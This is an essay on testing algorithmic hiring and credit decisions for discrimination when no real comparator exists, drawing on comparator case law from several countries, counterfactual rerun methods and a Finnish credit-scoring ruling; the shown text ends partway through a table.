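# Testing AI decisions for discrimination when no human comparator exists

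## What a comparator is and why AI decisions often lack one

In discrimination law, a comparator is someone whose treatment a person claiming discrimination compares with their own. Employers and lenders rarely admit that they turned someone down because of race or sex, so courts usually have to infer the reason, most often from how the same employer or lender treated a similar person of another race or the other sex. Computer programs that score, rank and select people now make or prepare many such decisions. The people they turn down often have no similar person to point to, so anyone testing the decision has to work out how such a person would have been treated.

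Suppose a woman applies online for a job as an analyst. A program scores her application 2 out of 5, the employer's recruiters read only applications that scored 4 or more, and she receives a form rejection letter. She suspects she was rejected partly because of her sex. She does not know who else applied or how they scored, and she may not know that applications were scored.

In legal terms she is the complainant, the person who says that a decision discriminated against them. Her sex is a protected attribute, a characteristic on which the law forbids employers and others to base certain decisions. Protected attributes vary by country and by sector. The textbook chapter *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* lists race, color, religion, sex and national origin under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment. Congress later added pregnancy. The 1974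 statute on credit also covers marital status and receipt of public assistance.

Her case would be strongest with an actual comparator, a real man in materially the same circumstances whom the employer invited to an interview. If she cannot find one, some legal systems let her use a hypothetical comparator, an imagined man in her circumstances whose treatment the court infers from other evidence. The British charity Citizens Advice recommends this in its guidance *Comparators in direct discrimination cases* when nobody's situation is close enough to the complainant's, for example because that situation has never come up. American courts have mostly wanted a real person. Goldberg (2011), in *Discrimination by Comparison*, urged them to consider the hypothetical comparator used in European law.

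A "human comparator" is therefore this other applicant, not the recruiter whose work the software took over. Comparing the program with the recruiter would not settle the woman's claim, because the program could treat women better than the recruiter did and still have marked her down for being a woman.

She could claim direct or indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination is worse treatment because of a protected attribute, for example if the program scored her lower because she is a woman. Indirect discrimination is a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, such as a penalty for career breaks that falls mostly on mothers and has little to do with the work. The nearest American concepts are disparate treatment and disparate impact. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) denies that the European and American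 notions are equivalent, while *Mutatis Mutandis* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2024) argues that they translate almost fully, at least for the comparator. An indirect claim compares groups, so she could bring one without finding an individual man, but she would need figures on how men and women fared, which she does not have.

A direct discrimination claim rests on a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened had some fact been different. For example, would the employer have made the same decision if a female applicant had been a man? According to *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024), researchers usually ask how an automated system would behave if the individual had a different value of the protected characteristic. Nobody can observe the answer, because the woman applied once, as a woman. A comparator stands in for the missing observation.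 If two applicants are alike except for their sex, and the employer rejects the woman and interviews the man, then sex is the most likely remaining explanation. Goldberg points out that this is still an inference and does not prove what actually motivated the employer.

How much a complainant needs a comparator depends on the purpose of the comparison. Goldberg treats it as a heuristic for detecting a hidden motive, so a woman without a comparator lacks one kind of evidence but may still prove her case with others. Some American judges have instead made comparison part of the definition of discrimination, so that a claim without a comparator fails. Goldberg's reading seems better, since the employment statute does not define discrimination by comparison and the Supreme Court has found discrimination where no comparator existed. But lower courts have often proceeded as if the stricter view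 were correct, so in practice their complainants' cases have depended on finding a suitable comparator.

### Why comparators go missing

Well before employers used AI, people alleging discrimination often could not find a comparator. American courts ask for a close match, in some circuits a "nearly identical" one, with the same supervisor, the same standards and similar conduct. In one case that Goldberg cites, a court rejected twenty-four proposed comparators. She traces the difficulty partly to changes in work. Factories that followed the engineer Frederick Taylor's model broke jobs into narrow standard tasks, so many workers did the same thing under the same rules, and a complainant could easily find a comparator among them. People in today's more flexible jobs have fewer exact counterparts.

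If the pool is very small, a court will suspect that some quirk of the complainant explains the result. Everyone in the pool may also share the attribute. A secretary lost her sex discrimination case partly because the colleagues in comparable positions who were supposedly treated better were also women. Perversely, an employer who mistreats every woman in an all-female department leaves each of them without a man to compare herself with.

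Other complainants lack a comparator because their job or circumstances are unique. A chief executive has no peer in the firm, and a university may employ only one specialist in a given field. In one case, an employer dismissed a woman for lateness the day before her maternity leave. An appeals court told her, in effect, to find a man who had been just as late for health reasons and was about to take a long sick leave.

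A deeper difficulty is that some attributes have no counterpart. No man is pregnant or breastfeeding, so the complainant must compare herself with somebody in a different condition, and the result depends on which condition the court accepts as similar. Combined attributes raise a related problem. If a black woman says an employer treated her worse because she is a black woman, it is unclear whether her comparator should be a white man, a black man or a white woman. She is also likely to be one of very few black women in the workplace, so the suspicion about small numbers applies here too.

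A hiring program may apply one scoring rule to thousands of people, which comes close to the single supervisor and uniform standards that courts look for. Those people may well include a man much like the rejected analyst, but she cannot use him as a comparator because his record is in a database she cannot see.

A current lawsuit shows how complete that secrecy could be. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, two job applicants, are suing Eightfold AI, a company that sells hiring software to large employers. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* alleges that Eightfold scores applicants from 0 to 5 on their supposed likelihood of success and ranks them against one another, and that employers typically review only the highly ranked. It also alleges that applicants have no meaningful chance to see or dispute the report. The suit, which Akin Gump's *AI Hiring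 Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) lists in a federal court in California, concerns consumer reporting and does not allege discrimination. Even a complete victory would do little for someone looking for a comparator, because the plaintiffs assert a right to inspect their own reports, and a comparator's score is in someone else's report.

The problem extends beyond one vendor. Some American states and New York City regulate hiring tools to address bias, but Fortune (2026) reported that AI decisions still happen mostly without job seekers' knowledge. In a report for the Council of Europe, *Legal Protection Against Algorithmic Discrimination in Europe*, Xenidis (2025) describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. People whom an algorithm had wrongly flagged for fraud struggled to find out how or why, let alone challenge the decision. French campaigners who requested the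 national family benefits agency's risk-scoring system obtained the source code of earlier models and a redacted list of variables.

Wachter and colleagues argue that the harm begins even earlier, because people may never suspect discrimination. A prejudiced manager's remarks or pattern of promotions can lead an employee to ask how colleagues were treated. An algorithm gives no such signal, so the person it disadvantages has no starting point for a claim. This argument may be overstated for systems whose results are public or easy to compare, but it fits private hiring scores well.

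Disclosure would not solve the whole problem, either. Even with the entire database, the analyst would have to decide which men in it were like her, which depends on what the program took into account. The complaint against Eightfold alleges that the company collects social media profiles, location data and records of internet and device activity. Two applicants with matching résumés could then differ greatly in the data the software uses, and with enough inputs every applicant becomes unique. Some systems also produce something different for each user, such as a personal price or a paragraph of advice. In those cases the complainant may have neither a similar person nor a similar result for comparison.

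### What a tester can do with a program

Once a recruiter has decided on a woman's application, nobody can repeat that decision with the same application from a man. Researchers send employers invented applications that differ only in the name, which shows how employers tend to behave but not how this recruiter would have treated a man. Asking the recruiter to explain the decision may not help, since people conceal their reasons and sometimes do not know them.

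Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that algorithms have an advantage here. One cannot tell what a complex program will do by reading its code, but a tester with access can resubmit the analyst's application with some feature altered and see whether the score changes. This lets the tester create a male comparator when no real man resembles her.

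The argument depends on good regulation. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require developers to keep all components of the system, including the training data, and make them available for examination and experiment. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. The rejected analyst, who has neither the program nor the right to use it, cannot test the system this way, but a regulator or an auditor might be able to.

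A tester who can rerun the program must still decide what to change in her application. Application forms for this kind of software often have no field for sex, because developers leave protected attributes out. Her application may still contain proxies, inputs that carry information about the attribute, such as her first name, a women's rugby club, or a fourteen-month gap after the birth of a child. Suppose the tester changes the name to a man's and the score stays at 2. Changing the name did not affect the score, but the gap may have. If the tester then closes the gap as well and the score rises to 4, one person will say that the program penalized her for something that happened to her as a woman. Another will say that it credited fourteen more months of experience, as it would for anybody. Running the program again will not settle this, because they agree about how it behaves and disagree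 about who her comparator is.

Alvarez and Ruggieri illustrate the disagreement with an example about tenure, a permanent academic post. A university grants tenure based only on the number of publications. It rejects Clara and Mike, who each have 12 papers, so Clara's claim fails if Mike is the comparator. But Clara is a mother, and research has found that motherhood reduces women academics' publications in a way that fatherhood does not reduce men's. Vincent has 18 papers and has tenure. If one accepts that Clara would have had about 18 without this effect, Vincent is the better match, and she has a claim when compared with him.

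Mike is an all-else-equal comparator, who differs from the complainant only in the protected attribute. Vincent is an adjusted comparator, whose other traits also change so as to remove the attribute's effects on them. Alvarez and Ruggieri use the Latin names ceteris paribus and mutatis mutandis, and define both by a measure of distance between people. Write *a* for the protected attribute and *x* for a person's other traits, with a prime for the comparator. An all-else-equal comparator satisfies

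*d*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ *ε* and *a* ≠ *a*′

where *d* measures how far apart two sets of traits are and *ε* is the largest difference that the tester will tolerate. For the adjusted comparator the measure takes in the attribute too, as *d̃*((*x*, *a*), (*x*′, *a*′)) ≤ *ε*, so that a woman with 12 papers and a man with 18 can count as close. Where the attribute has no influence on the other traits, the two definitions pick out the same people.

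Neither formula determines which differences matter. Somebody has to choose *d*, and Alvarez and Ruggieri regard this as a normative choice that has to be made whatever testing tool is used. They do not call either comparator the right one. Using Mike as the comparator isolates what the university itself did, and it seems harsh to call the university a discriminator because of how couples divide childcare. But a test that can only produce Mike will pass any employer who rewards an advantage that men acquired elsewhere.

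A test without a real comparator depends on two choices. The tester must decide what to switch, which might be a recorded attribute, a name, a set of proxies or, in the most ambitious versions, the whole course of a life as a member of another group. The tester must also decide whether to hold constant every other fact about the person or only those that the attribute did not help cause. The first choice limits the second, because anything switched along with the attribute cannot also be held constant. If the tester treats the fourteen-month gap as part of the analyst's sex, for example, her comparator will have more experience than she does.

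## What the law holds constant between complainant and comparator

Courts had to decide which facts about a comparator to hold constant long before anyone could rerun a program. Most of them start from the principle of treating like cases alike, which the British judge Lord Hoffmann called an axiom of rational behaviour. Another judge, Walker, remarked in *Treating like cases alike and unlike cases differently* that people quote the principle so often that it can sound like saloon-bar philosophy. Courts still have to decide which cases are alike. Legislatures have mostly given them only a word or two of guidance, such as "comparable" or "material", and left judges to work out the rest.

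### Britain and the material difference

Under section 13 of the Equality Act 2010, a person discriminates directly if, because of a protected characteristic (the Act's term for a protected attribute), they treat someone less favourably than they treat "or would treat" others. The words "would treat" allow a hypothetical comparator. Section 23 requires "no material difference between the circumstances relating to each case" when the complainant is compared with a real or hypothetical comparator.

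Parliament itself specified a few of the circumstances to be compared. In a disability claim, they include a person's abilities. If arthritis limits a typist to 30 words a minute and the employer wants 45, her comparator is someone without arthritis who also types 30. The employer would presumably have rejected that person too, so her direct discrimination claim fails. In a sexual orientation claim, having a civil partner or a same-sex spouse rather than an opposite-sex spouse is not a material difference. In *Bull v Hall* (2013), two hoteliers who let double rooms only to married couples had turned away two men in a civil partnership. The Supreme Court applied an earlier version of this rule, so the hoteliers could not rely on the difference between marriage and civil partnership, even though marriage was their real concern.

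Where the statute gives no such instruction, British courts look at the reason for the decision, an approach they took from the House of Lords' *Shamoon v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (2003). Shamoon, a chief inspector in the Northern Irish police, lost her responsibility for counselling junior officers, a kind of staff appraisal. Two male chief inspectors kept theirs, but there had been complaints about her and none about them.

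Lord Nicholls reasoned that nobody could tell whether the complaints were a material difference without knowing why Shamoon lost the responsibility. If she lost it because of the complaints, the two men were in a different position, and she needed to compare herself with a man who had attracted similar complaints. If the complaints had nothing to do with it, the difference was immaterial and the two men were good comparators. The imagined man raised the same problem, since a tribunal could not say how her superiors would have treated him without deciding why they had treated her as they did. Tribunals had been settling the comparison before the reason, and Lord Nicholls thought they might sometimes avoid "arid and confusing disputes" over the right comparator by asking mainly about the reason. Shamoon lost her case because she had no evidence that her superiors would have treated a man with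 similar complaints any better.

This comes close to making the comparator redundant, because a tribunal that must know the reason for the treatment before it can choose a comparator cannot use the comparator to discover that reason. In practice tribunals move back and forth between the two questions, and British judges have come to treat comparison much as Goldberg does, as an evidential tool.

In *Watt v Ahsan* (2007), a claim by a man whom the Labour Party had not selected as a candidate in local elections, Lord Hoffmann said that a real person who matches a complainant in every material way is probably uncommon, and that the parties will often dispute whether the differences matter. A tribunal can usually avoid resolving that dispute by treating the real person as an "evidential comparator", allowing for the differences, and forming a view of how the employer would have treated an imagined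 person who did match.

A recent decision shows how loose the match can be. Leicester City Council had opened a formal disciplinary investigation into a manager of Indian origin but dealt informally with white employees in similar circumstances. The council argued on appeal that the tribunal should have listed the similarities and differences. The Court of Appeal held that the tribunal did not have to, according to ICLR's law report, *Leicester City Council v Parmar* (2025). How close two cases are is a question of fact and degree, and the judges thought it self-evident that a comparison with fewer similarities is weaker evidence.

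### A comparator with the same score

The most useful recent British case for anyone testing software is the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Jones v The Secretary of State for Health and Social Care* (2025), although it concerned an ordinary interview. Nicholas Jones, who is of African-Caribbean descent, applied for a job at Public Health England. Two managers sifted the application forms and then interviewed four candidates. They asked everyone the same seven questions and disregarded the forms. Jones scored 52.5 out of 70. A white man, Candidate B, scored 55.5 and got the job.

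The employment tribunal that first heard the case rejected Candidate B as a comparator because his CV, experience and interview differed too much from Jones's. Instead, it imagined a white man who had filled in the same form as Jones and given broadly the same answers. It held that he would have received the same scores as Jones and also come second.

The appeal judges found this reasoning faulty. The interviewers had started with a "clean sheet", so the two men's CVs had played no part in the interview decision and differences between them could not be material. The judges also worried that the tribunal had made Jones's score part of the definition of his comparator, "thereby negating any possibility of discrimination". On a close reading, they decided that it had instead inferred equal treatment from the lack of any other sign of discrimination. But the tribunal had also refused to look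 at Jones's table comparing his answers and marks with Candidate B's, and the judges called that refusal irrational.

A tester can easily make the mistake that worried the judges. Suppose someone tests the employer in the analyst's case by comparing her with a man who also scored 2. The employer passes because its recruiters ignored everyone who scored 2, but she is complaining about the score itself. If she alleged instead that recruiters had picked out low-scoring men and passed over low-scoring women, it would be proper to hold the score constant. A program's output can therefore be a circumstance in one claim and the treatment in another, so the tester has to know which decision the complainant is challenging. Malik and Singh, in *Close—but close enough?*, a review of recent British appeals, draw the same lesson from *Jones*, that a tribunal should identify the treatment before it looks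 for comparators.

The *Jones* judges raised another possibility, which matters for software that ranks people against each other. Both men had passed the sift, and the first tribunal took this to mean that they had been treated the same at that stage. Suppose the managers had let Candidate B through only because he was white. Without that favour he would never have reached the interview, and Jones would have come first. To detect this, one has to imagine Candidate B without the favour, because Jones passed the sift anyway and imagining him as a white man would not reveal it.

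Parties still dispute whether a comparator is suitable. In the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Ladbrokes Betting & Gaming Limited v Ms Wahida Omi* (2025), the employer objected that a proposed comparator had become an employee only after many of the events in question. A loose comparison can wrongly favour the complainant as well as disadvantage them. Employment Cases Update's *Devon and Somerset Fire and Rescue Authority v Hunt* (2026) reports an appeal over a man whom a fire authority had dismissed after a disciplinary investigation. The appeal tribunal's president set aside a finding of sex discrimination, partly because the first tribunal had used an unsuitable comparator and relied on stereotypes.

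### The European Union and the missing man

The EU's equality directives define direct discrimination as treating one person less favourably than another "is, has been or would be treated in a comparable ...". The comparator can therefore be current, past or hypothetical. For a long time, equal pay claims generally required a real comparator.

Wendy Smith earned £50 a week at Macarthys Ltd, which had previously paid a man £60 for the job. In *Macarthys v Smith* (1980), the European Court of Justice allowed her to compare herself with him although he had left. She had also argued that a woman should be able to claim whatever she would earn if she were a man, even if no man had ever done the job. The court rejected this argument because it thought such a claim would require comparative studies of whole branches of industry. It confined the equal pay rule to work that men and women had actually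 done in the same establishment.

Courts have some reason to refuse hypothetical comparators in pay claims. A court can answer yes or no when it imagines how an employer would have treated a male applicant, but it has to settle on a sum of money when it imagines what the employer would have paid him. The refusal disadvantages women in jobs that few men do. Social Europe's *pay transparency closing the gender pay gap* gives cleaning and care work as examples, since many workplaces in those sectors have no man to use as a benchmark.

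The EU's 2023 pay transparency directive changed the rule. Under the text published by the Council of the European Union, a worker who can find no real comparator may use other evidence, including statistics or a comparison with how someone would be treated in a comparable situation. The worker and the comparator can have different employers if a single source sets their pay. Member states had until June 2026 to write the directive into national law.

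### The United States: "similarly situated" and "but for"

Title VII, the American employment discrimination statute, does not mention comparators. Federal courts introduced them as part of the prima facie case, the initial evidence that requires an employer to explain its decision. The courts usually require a comparator who is "similarly situated" to the complainant.

*Lewis v City of Union City* (2019) is the fullest recent attempt to define "similarly situated". Jacqueline Lewis, a black police detective in Georgia, had previously had a heart attack, and her doctor advised against the Taser shock that officers had to undergo in training. The department put her on unpaid leave and later dismissed her. She pointed to two white male officers who had failed fitness tests and been given 90 days to correct the problem. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and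 Georgia, replaced its requirement of a "nearly identical" comparator with one "similarly situated in all material respects". Ordinarily this means someone who engaged in the same basic conduct, under the same policy and usually the same supervisor, with a similar work history.

The two men did not qualify as comparators. The department had put them on leave years later under a different policy, and they could remedy their lack of fitness, while Lewis's condition looked permanent. The Eleventh Circuit later allowed her to pursue her claims on other evidence. The court and the British Parliament both use the word "material", but they apply it differently. A British tribunal could have considered the two officers as imperfect evidence about the department, whereas the Eleventh Circuit excluded them at the outset.

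The Supreme Court also has a simpler test, from *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v Manhart* (1978), which asks whether a person was treated in a way that "but for that person's sex would be different". The department took larger pension contributions from women's pay than from men's, because women on average live longer and draw more pension. Everyone accepted that the average was correct. The Court still found discrimination, because many of the women would not outlive the average man and had taken home less pay in the meantime. In effect the Court held a woman's job and salary constant, but not the life expectancy of women in general, because an average for her sex was not one of her own circumstances.

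Even the but-for test requires a choice of comparator, as *Bostock v Clayton County* (2020) shows. The county, in Georgia, fired Gerald Bostock after he joined a gay softball league, and the Supreme Court had to decide whether firing someone for being gay is discrimination because of sex. Justice Gorsuch wrote for the majority that courts applying the test "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". He imagined two employees attracted to men, one a man and one a woman, who were otherwise the same to the employer. If the employer fires only the man, it has punished him for something it accepts in a woman.

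Justice Alito replied in dissent that Gorsuch's example left out two people. An employer who fires gay people treats all four as follows:

| | Attracted to men | Attracted to women |
|---|---|---|
| **Man** | fired | kept |
| **Woman** | kept | fired |

Bostock is at the top left. If he becomes a woman and keeps the same partner, he moves down the column and keeps his job. If he becomes a woman and keeps the same orientation, he moves diagonally to the bottom right, and the employer fires him. Each move changes only his sex, the first if he is described as attracted to men and the second if he is described as gay.

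In slides written before the ruling, the logician McHugh (2020), in *Discrimination Law*, put the same point in equations. Both of his models contain the rule that the employer fires anyone who is gay. In one of them, attraction is a given fact and orientation follows from it:

Orientation = gay if Sex = Attraction

In one model, orientation is determined by sex and attraction. Changing Bostock's sex to female while holding his attraction to men constant makes him a straight woman, whom the employer keeps. In the other model, orientation is fixed and attraction follows from orientation and sex, so changing his sex makes him a woman attracted to women, whom the employer fires. Both models describe the employer's behavior identically, so no evidence about the employer could favor one over the other.

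The employers' lawyer made this objection at the hearing, in a passage that McHugh quotes. He said the employees were assuming their conclusion unless they could give a reason from outside the comparison for disregarding orientation. He was right that the comparison could not settle the matter, but his own choice of comparator needed an outside reason too. The majority found its reason in the statute, which protects individuals rather than men and women as groups. On this reading, an employer who fires a man for being attracted to men and a woman for being attracted to women has discriminated twice, and neither firing excuses the other.

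An audit that compares average firing rates for men and women would miss this. If the four groups in the table are the same size, the employer fires half the men and half the women. Yet changing the employee's sex while keeping the same partner would have reversed all four decisions.

McHugh suggests giving up the search for the one right comparator. On his proposal it is enough that some comparator shows a difference, that is, that there is some true fact about the person which, held constant while the attribute changes, makes the treatment change. Bostock wins on this test because his attraction to men is such a fact. The test may be too generous. A man disciplined for using the women's changing room would also win, because a woman who used the same room would not be in trouble, and the majority in *Bostock* expressly declined to decide about bathrooms and locker rooms. Anyone who wants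 Bostock to win and is unsure about the changing room needs a further reason for holding one fact constant and not the other. (Some philosophers doubt that it makes sense to imagine Bostock as a woman at all.)

### When the attribute causes the conduct

In *Purvis v New South Wales* (2003), the High Court of Australia had to decide how to treat behaviour caused by a disability. Daniel Hoggan had suffered brain damage as a baby. At his state high school he kicked, punched and swore at pupils and staff. The school suspended him several times and then excluded him, and his foster father complained of disability discrimination.

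The Australian statute required a comparison with how the school would have treated a pupil without the disability "in circumstances that are the same or are not materially different". The leading majority judgment accepted that Daniel's disturbed behaviour was part of his disability and not merely a result of it. But it took the circumstances to be all the objective features surrounding the school's decision, including his violence. Daniel's comparator was therefore an equally violent pupil without brain damage. The school would have excluded that pupil too, so it had not treated Daniel less favourably, and he lost.

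Two judges dissented. They thought that if the behaviour was part of the disability, it could not also be one of the circumstances the comparator shared. Otherwise, a court would be using what the statute protected as the reason the two cases differed. Their comparator was a pupil with neither the brain damage nor the violence, whom the school would have kept.

The choice of comparator almost settles whether the treatment was less favourable. Under the majority's test, a school treats a pupil less favourably only if it excludes them because of the diagnosis itself, and few schools would do that. With the dissenters' comparator, almost any sanction for violence that stems from a disability counts as less favourable treatment, so the outcome depends on whether the school has a defence. Schools had very little defence at the time, because the statute's exception for unjustifiable hardship covered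 a refusal to enrol a pupil but not a later exclusion. That gap makes the majority's choice easier to understand, since a school also has obligations to the people being kicked. But it seems to me a reason for a better defence, not for a comparator who hides the effect of the disability. In 2009 the Australian Parliament amended the definition of disability to include behaviour that is a symptom or manifestation of the disability, but it kept the comparison in circumstances that are not materially different.

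The House of Lords reached a similar result in *Lewisham v Malcolm* (2008). A tenant with schizophrenia had sublet his flat, and the council sought to evict him. The Lords compared him with a tenant without schizophrenia who had also sublet, and his claim failed. Times Higher Education's *House of Lords overrules accepted thinking in disability discrimination law* (2008) explained that the decision overturned the accepted view of who the comparator was. Parliament responded with section 15 of the Equality Act, which gives disabled people a separate claim when someone treats them "unfavourably" because of something arising from their disability. That section, which the UK Supreme Court considered in *Williams v The Trustees of Swansea University Pension & Assurance Scheme* (2018), has no comparator, and the defendant can answer a claim by justifying the treatment.

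### Canada's mirror comparator

Betty Hodge lived with a man for about two decades without marrying him, and left him some months before he died in 1994. The Canadian public pension scheme paid a survivor's pension to a widow who had separated from her husband but was still married to him. It paid an unmarried partner only if the couple were living together when one of them died. Hodge compared herself with separated wives and claimed that the scheme discriminated on the basis of marital status.

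In *Hodge v Canada* (2004) the Supreme Court rejected Hodge's comparison of herself with separated married spouses. Justice Binnie held that the comparator group must share the claimant's characteristics that are relevant to the benefit, except for the personal characteristic on which the claim is based. An unmarried couple's relationship ends in law when they stop living together for good, so Hodge was a former spouse rather than a separated one. The right comparator was a divorced woman, who also received no survivor's pension.

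The Court treated the rule Hodge was challenging as a fact about her. She complained that the law regarded a marriage as surviving a separation but an unmarried relationship as ending with it. The Court used that rule to classify her, held the classification constant, and found nothing left to compare. The rule is defensible, because living together is most of what distinguishes an unmarried couple from two people who are not a couple. If the Court accepted that defence, it could have given it as the justification for treating her differently, and the parties could then have argued about it.

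The legal philosopher Moreau (2006), in *Equality Rights and the Relevance of Comparator Groups*, criticized another part of the judgment, Justice Binnie's requirement that every stage of a discrimination claim proceed by comparison. She thought this dangerous because some discrimination is not comparative. In her example, a government stops captioning parliamentary debates and keeps only the sign-language interpreter, assuming that all deaf people sign. A deaf person who lip-reads and does not sign can object that officials stereotyped her and ignored who she was, regardless of what anyone else received. Moreau thought that pointing to a group that received the benefit is a convenient way to show that the government was providing one, but should not be a condition of the claim. The Supreme Court gave up the mirror requirement in *Withler v Canada* (2011).

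### Choosing what to control for

A court that lists the "material circumstances" is choosing what statisticians call control variables, the facts held constant in a comparison. In *Purvis* the judges agreed about what Daniel had done and why. They disagreed about whether a fair comparison could take his conduct into account, which is a legal and moral question. Someone testing a program for discrimination has to answer the same question about each of its inputs.

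Some entries on the list are fairly easy to decide. *Jones* gives good grounds for leaving out any fact the decision did not use, and for leaving out the score when the complainant objects to it. A fact that the legislature has told courts to disregard, like the difference between marriage and civil partnership in Britain, must also be left out, however much the decision-maker relied on it. The hard cases are facts that the protected attribute helped to cause and that the program uses for a reason its owner is willing to state, such as the analyst's fourteen-month career gap.

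There is a good case for holding these constant too. Matching on everything but sex isolates what the decision-maker itself did, as in the tenure example. Any difference it finds is also strong evidence of discrimination. If a program scores two applications differently when they differ only in the applicant's sex, and the tester has ruled out random variation, the employer has few other explanations to offer.

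A finding of no difference is worth much less. Write *f* for the program, *x* for everything it takes in about a person, and *a* for the protected attribute, and suppose that the developer has left *a* out of *x*. Strict matching on every input means that the complainant and comparator have the same *x*, so

*x* = *x*′ implies *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*′), whatever *a* and *a*′ are.

If a court counted every input as a material circumstance, the comparator would have to share all of the complainant's inputs, and the program would pass the test before anyone ran it, even if it relied heavily on proxies. A developer could then make almost any disadvantage lawful, at least as far as direct discrimination goes, by turning it into an input.

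Suppose a program marks down hesitant speech in recorded interviews, and an applicant with a stammer scores badly. Under *Purvis*, the tester would compare him with someone who has no stammer but hesitates just as often, and would find no discrimination. Under the dissenters' approach, the tester would compare him with a fluent speaker who gave the same answers, and would find a large effect. In Britain, the applicant could lose on direct discrimination and still sue under section 15, where the employer would have to justify marking people down for hesitating. A tester who ran only the *Purvis* comparison would not consider whether the employer could justify this.

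## Rerunning the system with the protected attribute changed

A tester who can run the program behind a decision can create a comparator from the complainant's own record by changing only the protected attribute. Suppose the analyst's application form had a field for sex and the program read it. Changing "female" to "male" and rerunning the program would give her a male comparator who matches her on every other input.

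Most of the work goes into making sure that nothing else differs between the two runs:

1. Recover the version of the program that made the decision, with its settings and pass mark. Vendors update their models, and the current version may score everyone differently.
2. Recover the inputs as the program received them, including any data that the vendor added. If the program ranks applicants against one another, the tester needs the rest of the pool too.
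3. Run the program and check that it returns the original result. If the analyst got a 2 and the tester gets a 3, something is missing.
4. Change the recorded attribute and nothing else, and run the program again.
5. If the same input can produce different outputs, repeat both runs many times.
6. Compare the scores as well as the decisions. A rise from 2 to 3 would not have got the analyst past the cut-off of 4, but it would still show that her sex had cost her a point.

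Write *x* for her other inputs, *a* for her recorded attribute, *a*′ for the changed one, and *Y* = 1 for a favourable decision. The effect of the change is a difference between two probabilities:

Δ = P(*Y* = 1 | *x*, *a*′) − P(*Y* = 1 | *x*, *a*)

If the program always gives the same output for the same input, each probability is 0 or 1, and one pair of runs is enough to show whether changing the attribute changes the decision. Programs built on large language models often give different outputs for the same input, so one pair is weak evidence. Suppose the program would invite the analyst to an interview half the time, whether she was recorded as a woman or a man. A single pair of runs would still show a rejection for the woman and an invitation for the man 25 percent of the time. If the program would instead invite her 30 percent of the time as a woman and 50 percent as a man, a single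 pair would show that result 35 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.5), which is only 1.4 times as often. With 100 runs of each version, the standard error of the estimated difference is about 0.07, so a real gap of 0.2 would usually be detectable. With 1,000 runs of each, the standard error is about 0.02.

Parviainen (2024), in *Challenges of Direct Discrimination in Algorithmic Recruitment*, considers tests of such systems highly complicated, if not impossible, because the same test can yield different results. That seems too pessimistic if the tester can run the program as often as necessary. But repeated runs show only how the program tends to treat people like the analyst, and she may want to know what would have happened to her. The program in the second example rejects 70 of every 100 women like her, and would reject 50 if they were all men. So at least 20 of the 70 were rejected because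 of their sex. The number could be as high as 50 if the random element affected the two cases very differently, and further runs cannot narrow that range. She can show that being a woman cut her chance of an interview by 20 percentage points, but not that she would probably have had one as a man.

### A Finnish credit decision

In July 2015 a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties, living in a sparsely populated part of Finland, tried to buy building materials online on credit. The finance company Svea Ekonomi turned him down. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the company first told him that it did not have to give a reason, and then that a scoring service had rated him using statistical methods. Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman investigated for more than a year and took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality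 Tribunal, which ruled against the company in decision 216/2017 of 21 March 2018.

The man had no record of missed payments, so his score depended on general facts about him. According to the Finnish financial supervisor's summary of the decision (FIN-FSA, 2020), these were his gender, age, native language and place of residence. For each group, the scoring system calculated what percentage of people had a poor credit history and awarded points accordingly. Men received fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. The company did not ask about his income.

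The rule is so simple that rerunning it takes only arithmetic. The man would get the credit if only his gender changed, or if only his native language changed to Swedish. There was little room to argue over the right comparator, because the company had collected almost nothing else about him to hold constant or adjust.

The result also depended on the pass mark. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the man scored 44 and would have scored 8 points more as a woman and 7 more as a Swedish speaker. With a pass mark of 50, either change would be enough for him to pass. With a pass mark of 55, neither would be enough alone, but both together would. A tester who changed one attribute at a time and looked only at the decisions would then find no discrimination on either ground. The Ombudsman had asked the tribunal to consider the combined effect of the attributes. *Algorithms in credit scoring* (2021),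 from Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, reports a finding of direct multiple discrimination.

The company argued that the law required it to assess creditworthiness, that this was an acceptable aim and that its methods were proportionate. Sargeant and Magnusson (2025), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, quote the tribunal's response. The tribunal accepted the aim, but held that assessing creditworthiness meant looking at the applicant's own credit history, income and assets, and that a lender could not decide solely by applying a model of how other people had behaved. It ruled out gender as a factor, and FIN-FSA adds that the tribunal found the use of native language particularly reprehensible. The tribunal thought age might be acceptable, mainly for young applicants. The company had offered no evidence that the average for an area was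 any guide to one resident's ability to repay.

Svea Ekonomi's country manager, Pasi Väre, told the Finnish news service MTV Uutiset that lending always involves an overall assessment, that many lenders used similar scoring, and that no outside body could set the company's criteria. The Ombudsman agreed that other lenders did the same. The tribunal prohibited the practice and imposed a fine of 100,000 euros, payable only if the company had not changed its practice within six months. The company said it would appeal but never did.

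The rerun shows that gender changed the decision, and nobody had to prove the company's averages wrong to show it. Men did default more often than women, just as women did live longer than men in the *Manhart* pension case. Whether a true average excuses the effect of gender on the decision is a legal question.

### Where the method breaks down

The Finnish system was unusual because its inputs included the protected attributes. If the developer has left them out, the tester has nothing to change, and the program passes the test automatically, as it does when a court holds every input constant.

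Andreeva and Matuszyk (2019), in *The law of equal opportunities or unintended consequences?*, illustrate what such a result can miss. They used about 79,000 car loans that a European bank had made between 2003 and 2009 to build two scoring models, one with gender and one without. They then worked out which unmarried applicants a lender would reject if it turned down 60 percent of them overall.

| | Men rejected | Women rejected | Effect of changing a man's recorded gender |
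|---|---|---|---|
| **Model with gender** | 71% | 45% | predicted odds of default fall by 37% |
| **Model without gender** | 65% | 54% | none |

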